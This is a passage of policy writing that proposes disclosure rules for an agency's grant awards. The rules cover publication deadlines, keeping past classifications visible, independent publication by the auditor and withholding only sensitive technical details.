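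Published reports let outsiders find out about a transfer, though they do not stop it. Within 60 days of each award, the agency should publish the grant's title, amount, classification and one-sentence reason, along with any later change. Old classifications should stay visible so nobody can reach a target by quietly reclassifying past grants. The auditor should not need the agency's permission to publish. If a finding could help an attacker, the agency could withhold the technical details but should still disclose that the project exists, what it cost and whether it met its aims.
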